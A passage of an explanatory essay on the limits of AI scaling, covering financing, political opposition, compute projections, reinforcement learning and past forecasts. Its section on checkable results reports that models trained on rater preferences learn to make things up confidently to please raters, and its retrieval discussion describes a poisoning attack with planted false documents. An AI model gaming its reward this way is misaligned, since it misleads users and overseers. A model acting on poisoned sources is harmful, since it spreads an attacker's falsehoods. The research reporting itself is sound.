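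Much of the debt depends on a few companies with short track records, and some of the guarantees come from their own suppliers. If Anthropic stopped paying for its chips, the most likely reason would be a slump in AI, which would hurt the guarantors at the same time. Delays add to the risk, because a company that has bought chips but has no finished building for them pays for equipment that earns nothing. In *Dylan Patel*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) discusses an even worse case, in which more than $10 trillion of AI investment by 2030 drives up interest rates and bankrupts countries that gain little from AI.

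A financial limit could also arrive suddenly. A turbine shortage builds up over years, but lenders can change their minds in a week.

#### The reply from revenue

The best response to these concerns is that customers are paying. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August 2026. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, then more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026. By May it had passed $47 billion, more than the annual rate of Anthropic's compute spending in the third quarter. OpenAI's revenue is somewhat below the $50 billion it planned to spend on compute in 2026, but close to it.

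Lenders have also committed money before the revenue arrived. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of debt funding a program that Anthropic announced when its annual revenue was below $9 billion. About $34.5 billion of it pays for over a gigawatt of Google's AI chips. A company set up for the purpose borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives. Another $15.2 billion pays for five data centers, and Google has promised to cover part of the losses if the firm renting them stops paying.

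Broadcom, which benefits when Google's chips sell, backs $30 billion of the chip debt, most of which pays 5.75% interest. The remaining $4.5 billion has no such backing and pays 8.5%, partly because its holders are also repaid last. So investors lent directly against Anthropic's prospects for only about an eighth of the chip debt. The lease payments have barely begun, and nobody yet knows how these loans would fare in a bad year.

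The reply seems right for the next year or two. Epoch AI notes that the price of renting an AI chip rose about 30% in 2026. If money were the tightest limit, chips would be going unsold and rents would be falling. The reply is weaker further out because it also depends on revenue continuing to grow. OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning at least $87 billion a year by August 2026. If that tripled every year, it would pass $7 trillion in 2030. Growth in spending will have to slow by then unless AI changes the whole economy.

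### Political consent

Public consent to data centers has no unit of measurement, so nobody can calculate its growth rate, but opposition is clearly rising. On 3 November 2026, US voters sided against data centers in nearly every local ballot measure about them. CNBC counted 41 of these measures in 10 states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to the news site Capital B. Opponents complain of higher electricity bills, heavy water use and dirty air.

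When one town refuses a project, the developer usually moves it somewhere else. A refusal is a bigger setback when the developer chose the site for its power supply. In New Mexico, regulators blocked a gas pipeline meant for Oracle's Project Jupiter, and Oracle invoked a contract clause normally reserved for disasters to protect itself against delay or cancellation. Google halted work on two data centers in Finland after local protests led to an environmental review. Local consent would become the first limit on computing growth if whole states or countries began to refuse, or if refusals became common in the few places with power to spare.

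Some of the pressure for a limit comes from inside the industry. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In November Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that government have the power to block risky training, and that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain.

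A wait of that length would slow the growth of compute slightly. If a developer's largest training run triples every 12 months and the rule delays each new run by a full 90 days, growth would fall from threefold to about 2.4-fold a year. The actual effect would probably be smaller, since the developer could keep buying chips and building data centers during the wait. A government that used the power to block training could slow growth far more.

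### From GPT-1 to GPT-6 Astra, and on to 2030

The growth of OpenAI's GPT models gives a rough trend to project forward. Epoch AI estimates 18 quintillion calculations (1.8 × 10¹⁹) for GPT-1 and almost 10²⁷ for GPT-6 Astra. Aatish Bhatia charted these widely repeated estimates for the New York Times in October 2026, in an article the Oman Observer republished as *What are data centers doing?* (2026).

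When a developer doesn't publish the number, as Info Data's *Quanta matematica serve per addestrare un’intelligenza artificiale?* (2026) explains, Epoch AI can work it out from the hardware:

compute = chips × seconds of training × calculations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved

OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. Each chip can do about 3 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second. If the chips achieved 30% of that, a typical share, they did about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations in total.

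GPT-1 came out in June 2018 and GPT-4 in March 2023. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, dates the launch of GPT-6 Astra to 3 September 2026. For two models released t years apart, the annual growth factor in compute is the later model's compute divided by the earlier model's, raised to the power 1/t.

| Interval | Increase in compute | Years | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 to GPT-4 | about 1.1 million-fold | 4.8 | about 19-fold |
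| GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra | about 50-fold | 3.5 | about 3.1-fold |
| GPT-1 to GPT-6 Astra | about 56 million-fold | 8.2 | about 8.7-fold |

The first interval is a poor guide to future growth because OpenAI started with a tiny model and could multiply its compute by renting or buying more chips, with almost no wait. The average over all eight years is misleading for the same reason. Epoch AI estimates that compute for the largest language models from any developer has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so even 3.1-fold is below the recent trend.

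Progress within the second interval was uneven. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI explains that post-training was then a small part of total compute and expanding it brought large gains, so developers put their limited compute there instead of into pretraining. Epoch AI expected that shift to last little more than a year before post-training also required a lot of compute.

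The projection uses a present growth rate of 3.1-fold a year, or doubling every seven and a half months. Half the rate means doubling about every 15 months, or 1.8-fold growth a year. The last two columns assume a four-month training run at 30% of the chips' full speed, and chips that improve their work per watt by a third every year, roughly as OpenAI's have.

| Pace | Compute of the largest GPT run, September 2030 | H100-equivalents needed | Power needed |
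|---|---|---|---|
| Present rate | 9 × 10²⁸ | 29 million | about 8 gigawatts |
| Half the present rate | 1 × 10²⁸ | 3 million | about 0.9 gigawatts |

If growth continued at half the present rate, the power of today's largest site would be enough. Growth at the present rate would require more than eight times that power, probably spread over several sites. It would also require more computing power than the whole world had bought by the end of 2025.

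Recent growth gives some reason to take the slower row seriously. Before GPT-6 Astra, the largest known training run was for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations. Doubling that took 14 months, very close to half the present rate. However, PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* reports plans to bring 400,000 of the chips online, four times as many as trained GPT-6 Astra. If OpenAI used them all for a run of similar length within about 15 months, it would return to the faster path.

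The pace of growth also affects when the text runs out. Under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a training run of 2.7 × 10²⁸ calculations needs 300 trillion tokens, which is Epoch AI's estimate of the usable stock. Runs would reach that size in the second half of 2029 at the present growth rate and in mid-2032 at half that rate. Using part of the compute for post-training would delay both dates.

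#### A slowdown or a stop

Developers are unlikely to hit a fixed maximum for any of the five inputs by 2030. The physical limits are mostly delays in getting turbines, grid connections and chip factories, which slow growth without ending it. Money can shorten some of these delays. A financial limit could be sharper, but it could also lift quickly if revenue recovered. Voters or governments could impose a limit at any time, and only this kind of limit could stop large training runs while chips, power and money were all available.

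Computing power could still grow substantially even if spending on chips stopped rising. The world bought about 13 million H100-equivalents in 2025 and, at 2.5-fold growth, would buy about 33 million in 2026. If spending then stayed flat and each dollar continued to buy 30% more computing power every year, as it has in the past, sales would be about 43 million in 2027, 56 million in 2028 and 73 million in 2029. The total would reach around 225 million by the end of 2029 if nobody scrapped old chips.

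The faster projection for 2030 would require 29 million of these chips, or about 13%, for four months. OpenAI had 10% to 15% of the world's working compute at the end of 2025, so it would have to use nearly all of its compute for a single training run, leaving almost none for its customers. The slower projection would take about a tenth of its chips. If spending levels off, growth closer to the slower projection is therefore much more likely than a halt.

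## Measuring what extra computing buys in ability

If developers get ten times as much computing power over the next few years, how much more their models can do will depend on how the developers use it. How large the gain appears will also depend, more than most people expect, on how researchers measure ability, because the same improvement can look like almost no progress on one measure and a large jump on another.

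### The same progress on five measures

A hypothetical model works through tasks step by step, with the same chance of a mistake at every step and no way to correct one. Training first cuts its error rate per step from 10% to 1%, then from 1% to 0.1%.

| Measure | 10% errors | 1% errors | 0.1% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss per step | 0.105 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| Score on one-step questions | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
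| Score on 50-step tasks | 0.5% | 61% | 95% |
| Length of task it finishes half the time | 7 steps | 69 steps | 693 steps |
| Cost per solved 50-step task, at $1 an attempt | $194 | $1.65 | $1.05 |

The last row assumes that recognizing a correct result costs nothing.

On one-step questions, the second round of training seems to have achieved almost nothing, because a score of 99% leaves hardly any room for improvement. Scores on a saturated benchmark (a standard test on which the model is already near the maximum) level off even while the model keeps improving. On the 50-step tasks, the same model goes from nearly useless to fairly good in a single round. The length of task it can finish grows tenfold in each round. A customer who pays per solved task would save an enormous amount after the first round and a small amount after the second.

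Under the corrected scaling law, each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the loss above the floor. If mistakes per step also fell by a third, the model could finish tasks about 50% longer. But mistakes may not fall at the same rate as loss, because loss is an average over every token, most of which are easy to predict, while one wrong number can ruin an answer. Real models can also catch some of their own mistakes, and real tasks have both easy and hard steps. A smooth loss curve is therefore compatible with slow, steady or sudden gains on any particular task.

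Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, separate two claims that people often conflate. The weak claim, which experiments can refute, is that error falls as a power law of compute. The strong claim is that new abilities appear unexpectedly as error falls. They argue that no experiment can refute the strong claim, because it doesn't specify which abilities will appear or when. Anyone who uses the loss curve to predict a halt in progress has a similar problem, because the curve doesn't show which abilities will appear or when.

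Most charts of AI scaling put compute on a logarithmic axis, where each equal step to the right multiplies compute by ten. A straight line on such a chart means that each tenfold increase in compute brings the same gain in ability, so progress that looks steady requires ever larger increases in compute. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, stresses in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026) that the gains are steady but come from exponentially growing inputs, so they can't continue forever.

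### Spending it on pretraining

More pretraining compute allows for a bigger model, more training text or both. The scaling law for loss gives the measured effect, with the diminishing returns described earlier. However, some of the benefit appears only after later training.

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), researchers trained models of 10 sizes on 11 compute budgets, the largest budget a thousand times the smallest, and tested them on puzzles whose answers are sequences of moves. At every size, more pretraining raised the scores. After further training on worked solutions, the models with more pretraining still scored higher, so extra pretraining gave reinforcement learning a better starting point. But Chinchilla took about nine thousand times as much compute as the largest of these experiments, so they can't rule out that scores level off at the scale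 of today's leading models.

Ord wrote in October 2025, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, that the growth of pretraining had stalled. That now looks doubtful, because Epoch AI's estimate of total training compute is about 50 times as large for GPT-6 Astra as for GPT-4, although pretraining's share of that total is not known from the estimate.

### Spending it on reinforcement learning

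In a typical reinforcement learning setup, the model attempts each problem 16 times and a program marks every attempt 1 (right) or 0 (wrong). The training program then subtracts the problem's average mark from each mark. If 4 of the 16 attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. Training makes the tokens in the successful attempts more probable and those in the failures less probable. The model learns nothing from a problem it always or never solves, because every mark equals the average.

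Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, measured how far this can go. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one chip running for one hour is one GPU-hour), mostly to train a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. They tested it on 1,000 problems that they had kept out of training, and fitted an S-shaped curve to the results:

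R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the share of attempts that succeed after C units of compute, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the ceiling that R approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. The team measured a B of 2.01 for its best method. With B at 2, the model has made 80% of its total gain at twice C_mid, 94% at four times and 99% at ten times, so compute beyond that adds almost nothing.

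The team called that method ScaleRL. To test the formula, they fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and predicted the next 50,000. The results closely followed the predicted curve, which had a ceiling of about 61%.

Each ceiling applies to one model, one set of problems and one training method, so it is weaker evidence for the scaling-limited view than it first appears. Doing the calculations in the model's last layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61% in one comparison. Removing that change from the finished recipe made little difference for the 8-billion-parameter model, so the recipe's changes partly substitute for one another. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens per attempt instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but led to a higher ceiling. A much larger model, Llama 4 Scout, surpassed the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the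 reinforcement learning compute.

#### Ord's case that it scales poorly

Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025) compares two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. Both plot scores on AIME, a hard school mathematics competition, against compute. Multiplying inference compute by 100 raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. That is about half the slope, so going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute. A later OpenAI chart covering o1 and o3 roughly fits this estimate, with a 10,000-fold increase taking the score from about 26% to 88%.

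Reinforcement learning is inefficient partly because the model learns little from each attempt. It may write thousands of tokens and then receive a single signal of whether the result was right or wrong, whereas in pretraining it gets a correction at every token.

Ord argues that the early gains from reinforcement learning took little extra compute only because developers had been using almost none for it. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, multiplying it by ten raises total training compute by about 9%. Once the two are equal, multiplying it by ten makes the total 5.5 times larger. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached that point in July 2025. Ord expected perhaps another jump or two in reasoning beyond GPT-5 before further gains from reinforcement learning required large increases in total compute.

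Ord also estimates that reinforcement learning would need a millionfold increase in compute to match the gain from one GPT generation to the next, which took about 100 times more pretraining compute. This estimate is much less reliable because it depends on two older estimates that a 100-fold increase in training compute improves performance as much as a 1,000-fold increase in inference compute, and one of those comes from experiments on board games.

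#### Replies and newer measurements

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the evidence for the 10,000-fold rule is thin. The slopes were read off a few points on charts from one company, which had removed the numbers from the compute axis. Better methods can also change the slope. On comparable tests, ScaleRL's slope was more than twice as steep as that of GRPO, a widely used older method. By Ord's arithmetic, doubling the slope would reduce the 10,000-fold requirement to 100-fold. But ScaleRL ran at much smaller scale than o1 or o3, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how efficient the method behind those models already was.

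Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that the model's success rate rose steadily with the logarithm of training steps, including on tasks not used in training. This supports the claim that the curve is smooth, but Meta was announcing its own product and published no cost comparison that would settle Ord's point.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues ran the most informative newer test in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026). They trained a 14-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family, once on mathematics alone and once on mathematics with some programming. After 200 training steps, they fitted each run with an S-curve, which has a ceiling, and a straight line on a logarithmic axis, which does not, and both fitted almost perfectly. When they continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the compute, the mathematics-only run stayed closer to the straight line, while the mixed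 run flattened and followed the S-curve.

Even an excellent straight-line fit can't establish whether a ceiling is near, because the middle of an S-curve is almost straight and the same data could fit either. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) finds a related problem outside language models. In Craftax, a survival game used to test learning programs, no single straight-line law described the best use of compute throughout training.

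Cheng and colleagues also tested whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities or makes existing ones more dependable. They compared success on one attempt with success on at least one of 1,024 attempts. For example, a model that solves one problem 50% of the time and another 1% of the time averages 25.5% on one attempt, but it will almost certainly solve both if given 1,024 attempts at each. If training changes those rates to 90% and zero, the one-attempt average rises to 45%, but the model can then solve only the first problem.

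This was the most common pattern in their results, especially in mathematics. The opposite happened on BoxNet, a planning task that the original model rarely solved. Training raised one-attempt success on it from 3.8% to 9.9%, and success within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. In a sample of written solutions, the trained model used an average of 2.66 strategies per question, down from the original model's 3.24. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's solutions used a strategy absent from the original model's 16 attempts at the same question. Some of those strategies might have appeared in a larger sample from the original model, so they aren't proof of new abilities.

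### Why checkable results matter so much

Reinforcement learning requires grading a very large number of attempts. Cheng and colleagues ran 200 training steps, each with 512 problems and 16 attempts per problem, for a total of about 1.6 million attempts. A person grading one attempt a minute would need over 27,000 hours, or roughly 13 years of full-time work. A program can grade an attempt almost instantly, at almost no cost, by comparing a number with the right answer or running a piece of code.

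The verdicts also have to be right, because training strengthens whatever earns the reward. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) note in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hesitant ones. A model trained on such ratings can learn to make things up confidently, and more compute would then make it better at pleasing raters without making it more accurate. Automatic checks can also reward the wrong thing. A program that tests only the final answer rewards lucky guesses and nonsensical working as much as sound working when the answer is right.

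This matters more to developers because skill learned on checkable problems does not carry over reliably to other tasks. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, it sometimes did. Training on mathematics consistently improved mathematics, but on many other tasks, when the Qwen model and one from Google's Gemma family were trained on the same problems, one improved and the other got worse. Adding programming problems improved programming but not every other skill. The newsletter AI as Normal Technology had earlier made a similar point about self-play, the method behind AlphaZero. Self-play suits self-contained games and perhaps programming, but the newsletter expected such fields to be exceptions.

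The gains in mathematics and code from extra computing may be a poor guide to gains in abilities that have no quick test of success, which could include social skill.

### Spending it on longer reasoning

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. It can draw on these steps as it continues, so it can break a problem into parts, try an approach and go back if that fails. With more tokens, it can do more of this. A developer can also use more computing by running several attempts or several cooperating agents at once.

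The effects of reinforcement learning and longer reasoning are hard to separate, because reinforcement learning makes longer reasoning useful. Ord compared Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.6 with its reasoning successor, Sonnet 3.7. Training somewhat improved answers of the same length, but most of the gain came from chains of reasoning about 30 times longer. On several tests, a 100-fold increase in inference compute raised reasoning models' scores from about 20% to 80%. On some other tests, scores level off earlier.

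Running many attempts in parallel works very well when something can check the answers. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time and its attempts are independent, 100 attempts have a 99.4% chance of including a correct one. Without a checker, someone still has to find the correct one among the failures. Being able to check answers also helps during training.

Longer reasoning costs money every time a model answers. A developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over all its users, but using thirty times as many tokens per answer makes the computing for each answer cost roughly thirty times as much. Ord therefore doubts that inference can replace training as a source of progress, and adds that it gives a model more time without making it more intelligent.

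In Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, Ryan Greenblatt objects that part of this extra cost reflects larger tasks. A person also takes longer to write a program than to fix one line of it. If a model completes a task ten times larger with ten times the tokens, its cost relative to a human's hasn't changed. Longer reasoning becomes a costly substitute for ability only when extra tokens bring shrinking returns on the *same* task. Greenblatt suspects that most progress during 2025 did not rely on this costly substitute, with exceptions such as some of the advances behind gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. For a customer, cost per solved task relative to the cost of human work is therefore a better measure than tokens per answer.

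### Getting more from the same compute

Models can also become more able without more compute, because developers find better methods. Meta says that Muse Spark's pretraining reaches the same ability as Llama 4 Maverick, released a year earlier, with less than a tenth of the compute. The company achieved this by changing the model's design, training procedure and choice of data. Some of the gain may come from Meta catching up with rivals, so a tenfold saving in a year is probably faster than the field's normal pace.

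Villalobos and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by 60% each year, which is equivalent to multiplying compute by 2.5 annually. At that rate, a developer whose compute stayed fixed for two and a half years would gain about as much as from a tenfold increase in compute. Counting only the developer's chips would miss this gain.

The cost of using a model at a given level of ability falls too. On FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, Epoch AI found that OpenAI's o4-mini needed 43 million output tokens to score about 27% in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. GPT-5.2 had a higher price per token, so the cost fell about threefold in those eight months. That is a rate of about fivefold a year, the low end of Epoch AI's rough estimate of five- to tenfold.

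Several changes contribute to this. Developers train small models to imitate the reasoning of large ones, chips do more computation per dollar, and models learn to reason more briefly. During training, Meta penalized Muse Spark for thinking too long. The model first improved by thinking longer, then learned to solve the same problems with far fewer tokens, then lengthened its reasoning again and scored even higher.

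This weakens Ord's worry about a permanent burden. A task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years, if the fastest decline holds. Epoch AI gives reasons why it might not. Small models trained to imitate large ones tend to be more brittle, and benchmarks may overstate their abilities. Models below a certain size probably also can't be good general agents.

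Developers need compute even to find better methods, because they have to run experiments. The longest ScaleRL run used 100,000 GPU-hours, and the whole study used more than 400,000. Khatri and colleagues also found that some methods that looked best in small runs fell behind in large ones, so a developer short of compute might choose the wrong one.

### Hooker's case against relying on scale

Sara Hooker, a member of the AI100 panel and former head of the research group Cohere Labs, has made the best-known recent argument that bigger isn't reliably better. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) asked whether training compute is a good guide to a model's risks. The later essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling* broadens the argument, describing the relationship between training compute and performance as highly uncertain and rapidly changing.

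Hooker's main evidence is that small models now beat much larger ones. *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* (Dubach, 2026) recounts her examples: Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters outperforms Falcon with 180 billion, and Aya 23 with 8 billion beats BLOOM with 176 billion. Hooker finds the same trend across two years of submissions to a public leaderboard. She also argues that scaling laws reliably predict only pretraining loss, not performance on the tasks people care about. Finally, she observes that leading laboratories are adding conventional software tools to their models, which improves them without a larger network.

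Parameter counts exaggerate the first point. Meta trained the small Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion. By the usual formula for compute, training took about 7 × 10²³ calculations for Llama and about 4 × 10²⁴ for Falcon. The small Llama is one twenty-second the size of Falcon but used nearly a fifth of the compute. BLOOM's developers used only about 0.37 trillion tokens, so its training took about 4 × 10²³ calculations, less than the small Llama's. Beating Falcon with so much less compute is still a real gain, and it came from better data and methods.

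These examples also compare an old large model with a new small one. A developer deciding what to build next has to compare two new models made with the same methods, and the larger one usually performs better. Llama 4 Scout's much higher ceiling in the ScaleRL study is an example. Hooker makes a strong case against the idea that a company can make progress just by making models bigger. But her case doesn't support the scaling-limited view's further claim that ability will stop growing, because the better methods that let new small models outperform old large ones also increase ability.

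### Proposed limits that no amount of scale could remove

Mohsin and colleagues try to show that five weaknesses of language models are permanent: hallucination (stating false things fluently), poor use of long texts, weak reasoning, unreliable retrieval of documents, and poor matching of images with language. If they were right about models as people now use them, some failures would remain no matter how much compute was added. Whether they are right depends largely on what each proof assumes.

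#### Hallucination

The first theorem uses diagonalization, a method that goes back to Georg Cantor. The proof lists every possible model and every possible question. It then defines the "true" answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the true answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's, and so on, so every model is wrong at least once.

Adding tools doesn't avoid this, since a model with a calculator and a search engine is still a computable system and can go on the proof's list. But the proof defines the correct answers so that they contradict the models, so it doesn't show that any model must be wrong about a question a person would ask. It also counts "I don't know" as a wrong answer, although a user would prefer that to a hallucination.

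A second theorem extends the result to infinitely many errors per model. The printed proof mistakenly contradicts each model only once, because it picks the model to contradict by taking the remainder of k divided by k + 1, which is always k. Going through the list so that every model comes up infinitely often repairs the proof, but the objections to the first theorem also apply to this one.

The third theorem concerns the halting problem, the task of deciding whether any given program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program. A model that must always answer yes or no will therefore be wrong about infinitely many programs, with or without tools. If it may decline to answer, it can avoid these errors by answering only when it has run the program to its end or found a proof that a checker accepts.

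The last two results are closer to ordinary use. A model of finite size can't store unlimited information, and it has to learn facts with no pattern, such as millions of people's birthdays, one by one. Mohsin and colleagues cite a finding that GPT-4's factual precision was above 90% for very well-known people but below 40% for obscure ones. These proofs assume that the model has to answer from its own memory. A model that can look up birthdays has to learn only how to search, so it is limited instead by what the records contain.

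#### The other four limits

| Weakness | Main assumption | Does it hold for models with tools, checkers or newer training? |
|---|---|---|
| Long texts | Training rarely uses distant passages, and a relevant passage doesn't stand out more as the text grows | Not necessarily: developers can train on longer texts, and a model can search in pieces |
| Reasoning | The model learns only to produce likely text | No: reinforcement learning rewards correct results, and programs can do calculations |
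| Retrieval | One search has to fit all the evidence into a limited space | Partly: a model can search again, but bad sources remain |
| Images | Developers attach a vision system to a language model that they leave unchanged | No for models that learn from images and text together |

For long texts, the central theorem concerns attention, the mechanism a model uses to weigh each token against the others. To keep the same share of attention among N tokens, a relevant token needs a score advantage that grows with the natural logarithm of N. The model must learn to produce this advantage in training, but the requirement grows slowly, rising by about 6.9 when the text goes from a thousand tokens to a million. In practice, however, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 built for 128,000 tokens made good use of only about 64,000.

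The discussion of reasoning contains no comparable theorem, and the tools it recommends weaken its case. In one method it describes, the model writes a short program and an ordinary computer runs it. On a set of school mathematics problems, this raised accuracy to about 72%, compared with between 55% and 65% when the model did the working in words. Those results are old, but tools still help with calculation. They help less when the hard part is deciding what to calculate.

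The argument about images depends heavily on how developers build the system. In one video model, each text token received 157 times as much attention from output tokens as each visual token did. Meta built Muse Spark to handle images from the start, so the argument's assumption of an unchanged language model doesn't apply to it, though this alone doesn't prove that it interprets images well.

Retrieval's problem is the hardest of the four to fix. Mohsin and colleagues cite an attack in which someone plants five false documents per targeted question in a collection of millions, and the model gives the attacker's chosen answer about 90% of the time. A larger model might notice more contradictions, and repeated searches might find better evidence. But a checker that uses the same collection can confirm the same falsehood, and for many questions, including most about a private person's life,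 there may be no second source.

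## Checking past forecasts of a limit against what happened

Skeptics have been predicting a limit to AI progress for years, so there is now a record to check. Scoring a forecast means stating its quantity, threshold and date, then looking up the result. "AI is about to hit a wall" lacks all three, so whoever made it can always reply that the wall is still ahead. A forecast that can be scored is "No model will solve half of FrontierMath before 2028." It would have failed, because the best score on that mathematics benchmark had reached 94% by September 2026. The fairest way to handle a vague forecast is to score more than one reading of it.

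### Marcus's wall

In March 2022, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published an essay titled "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall." He complained that larger models still made things up and reasoned badly, and that the measures that improved with scale didn't capture understanding. The essay set no threshold or date. Read as a forecast that progress would stop, it failed within about a year, when GPT-4 did far better than its predecessor on professional exams. It did much better as a forecast that language models would stay unreliable, since GPT-4 had trouble with facts about obscure people. But an unreliable model can still improve quickly, so Marcus being right about unreliability gives little support to the scaling-limited view.

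According to The Obsolete Newsletter, Marcus was arguing by April 2024 that language models had reached diminishing returns. The newsletter's author, a freelance journalist, made a similar forecast that June. This version of the forecast is easier to test, and by the end of the year it looked fairly accurate.

### The disappointing training runs of 2024

In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had improved on GPT-4 by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and might not beat existing models at programming. Reuters found delays and disappointing results at other leading laboratories. It also quoted Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and perhaps the most influential advocate of scaling, as saying that the gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued.

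The Obsolete Newsletter points out that Sutskever had a stake in this story, because his new company had far less money than its rivals. His change of view was also narrower than it sounded. He told Reuters that "scaling the right thing matters more now than ever," which is not a forecast that progress will end.

The newsletter's author had predicted that the next jump would be much smaller than the one to GPT-4. For Orion, which OpenAI released in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, that was correct. But a smaller jump doesn't show that the scaling law had broken. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ calculations to train and GPT-4 about 2 × 10²⁵, or roughly 65 times as many. OpenAI hasn't published the figure for Orion, so suppose it was ten times GPT-4's. If each tenfold increase removes a third of the error above the floor, the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 removed about 52% of that error. The step to Orion would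 then remove a third of what was left, or 16% of the original amount. The formula itself predicts a second gain less than a third the size of the first. (This is rough, partly because OpenAI trained GPT-3 on much less text than the formula recommends.)

The skeptics were right that pretraining alone would bring smaller gains per dollar, but wrong to treat this as a forecast of overall progress. Even the newsletter's author, who clearly distinguished the two and saw OpenAI's reasoning model o1 as a possible way forward, expected AI to improve more slowly than it had over the previous twelve years.

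One way to check forecasts of a limit is to track the time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. It is the length of task, in working time for a human expert, that a model completes half the time. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025), Greenblatt estimated that it had doubled about every 210 days historically, every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025. That is growth of about 3.3-fold a year historically and 6.5-fold a year in 2025. Greenblatt also noted that several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's had produced no very large jumps. Progress sped up in 2025 despite these disappointing runs, mostly because developers had turned to reinforcement learning and longer reasoning.

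Investment gives a weaker check because investors can be wrong for years. The newsletter's author expected investment to collapse if deep learning was hitting a wall. Instead, the largest cloud companies planned to spend far more in 2026 than they had in 2025.

### A skeptical forecast from 2026

In June 2026 the technology writer Ed Zitron argued in *AI Is Slowing Down* (Zitron, 2026) that AI needs at least $3 trillion in revenue by the end of 2030 to survive. This forecast is about money instead of ability. It has a quantity, a threshold and a date, but it isn't obvious whether the $3 trillion is a running total or an annual rate.

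That makes little difference. OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning about $100 billion a year by July 2026. If they had to supply the whole sum themselves, their revenue would have to double every year until the end of 2030 to reach a running total of $3 trillion, or grow about 2.1-fold a year to reach an annual rate of $3 trillion. Both companies have recently grown faster than that, but keeping it up for more than four years would be extraordinary, so the forecast remains open.

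Zitron miscalculates the cost of planned data centers. He multiplies 190 gigawatts by $80 billion to $100 billion per gigawatt and gets $9.5 trillion to $15 trillion, but the product is $15 trillion to $19 trillion. If developers build all of that capacity, the financing problem is worse than he supposed.

Zitron's older forecasts have done badly. In November 2024 he described Meta as "kind of a dying company" and argued that Google and Microsoft had also run out of ways to grow. In *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, the programmer and blogger Dan Luu checked the accounts and found that Meta's revenue rose 22% in 2025 and 30% in the first half of 2026, while revenue growth at Google's parent company rose from 15% to 23%. Meta's profit growth did slow, from 48% in 2024 to 10% in early 2026, so a forecast of thinner margins would have scored better. Luu notes that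 a forecaster's record doesn't always reflect the quality of the arguments, but faults Zitron's arguments too. One inferred trouble at Meta from outside estimates of Facebook's user numbers, while Meta's own figures showed no sustained decline.

### How the optimists did

Company leaders have made many forecasts that did not come true on time. In March 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026) reports that this had not happened by September. The forecast gives a threshold and a date but doesn't specify whose code it covers, and 90% of Anthropic's code would be much easier to reach than 90% of everyone's.

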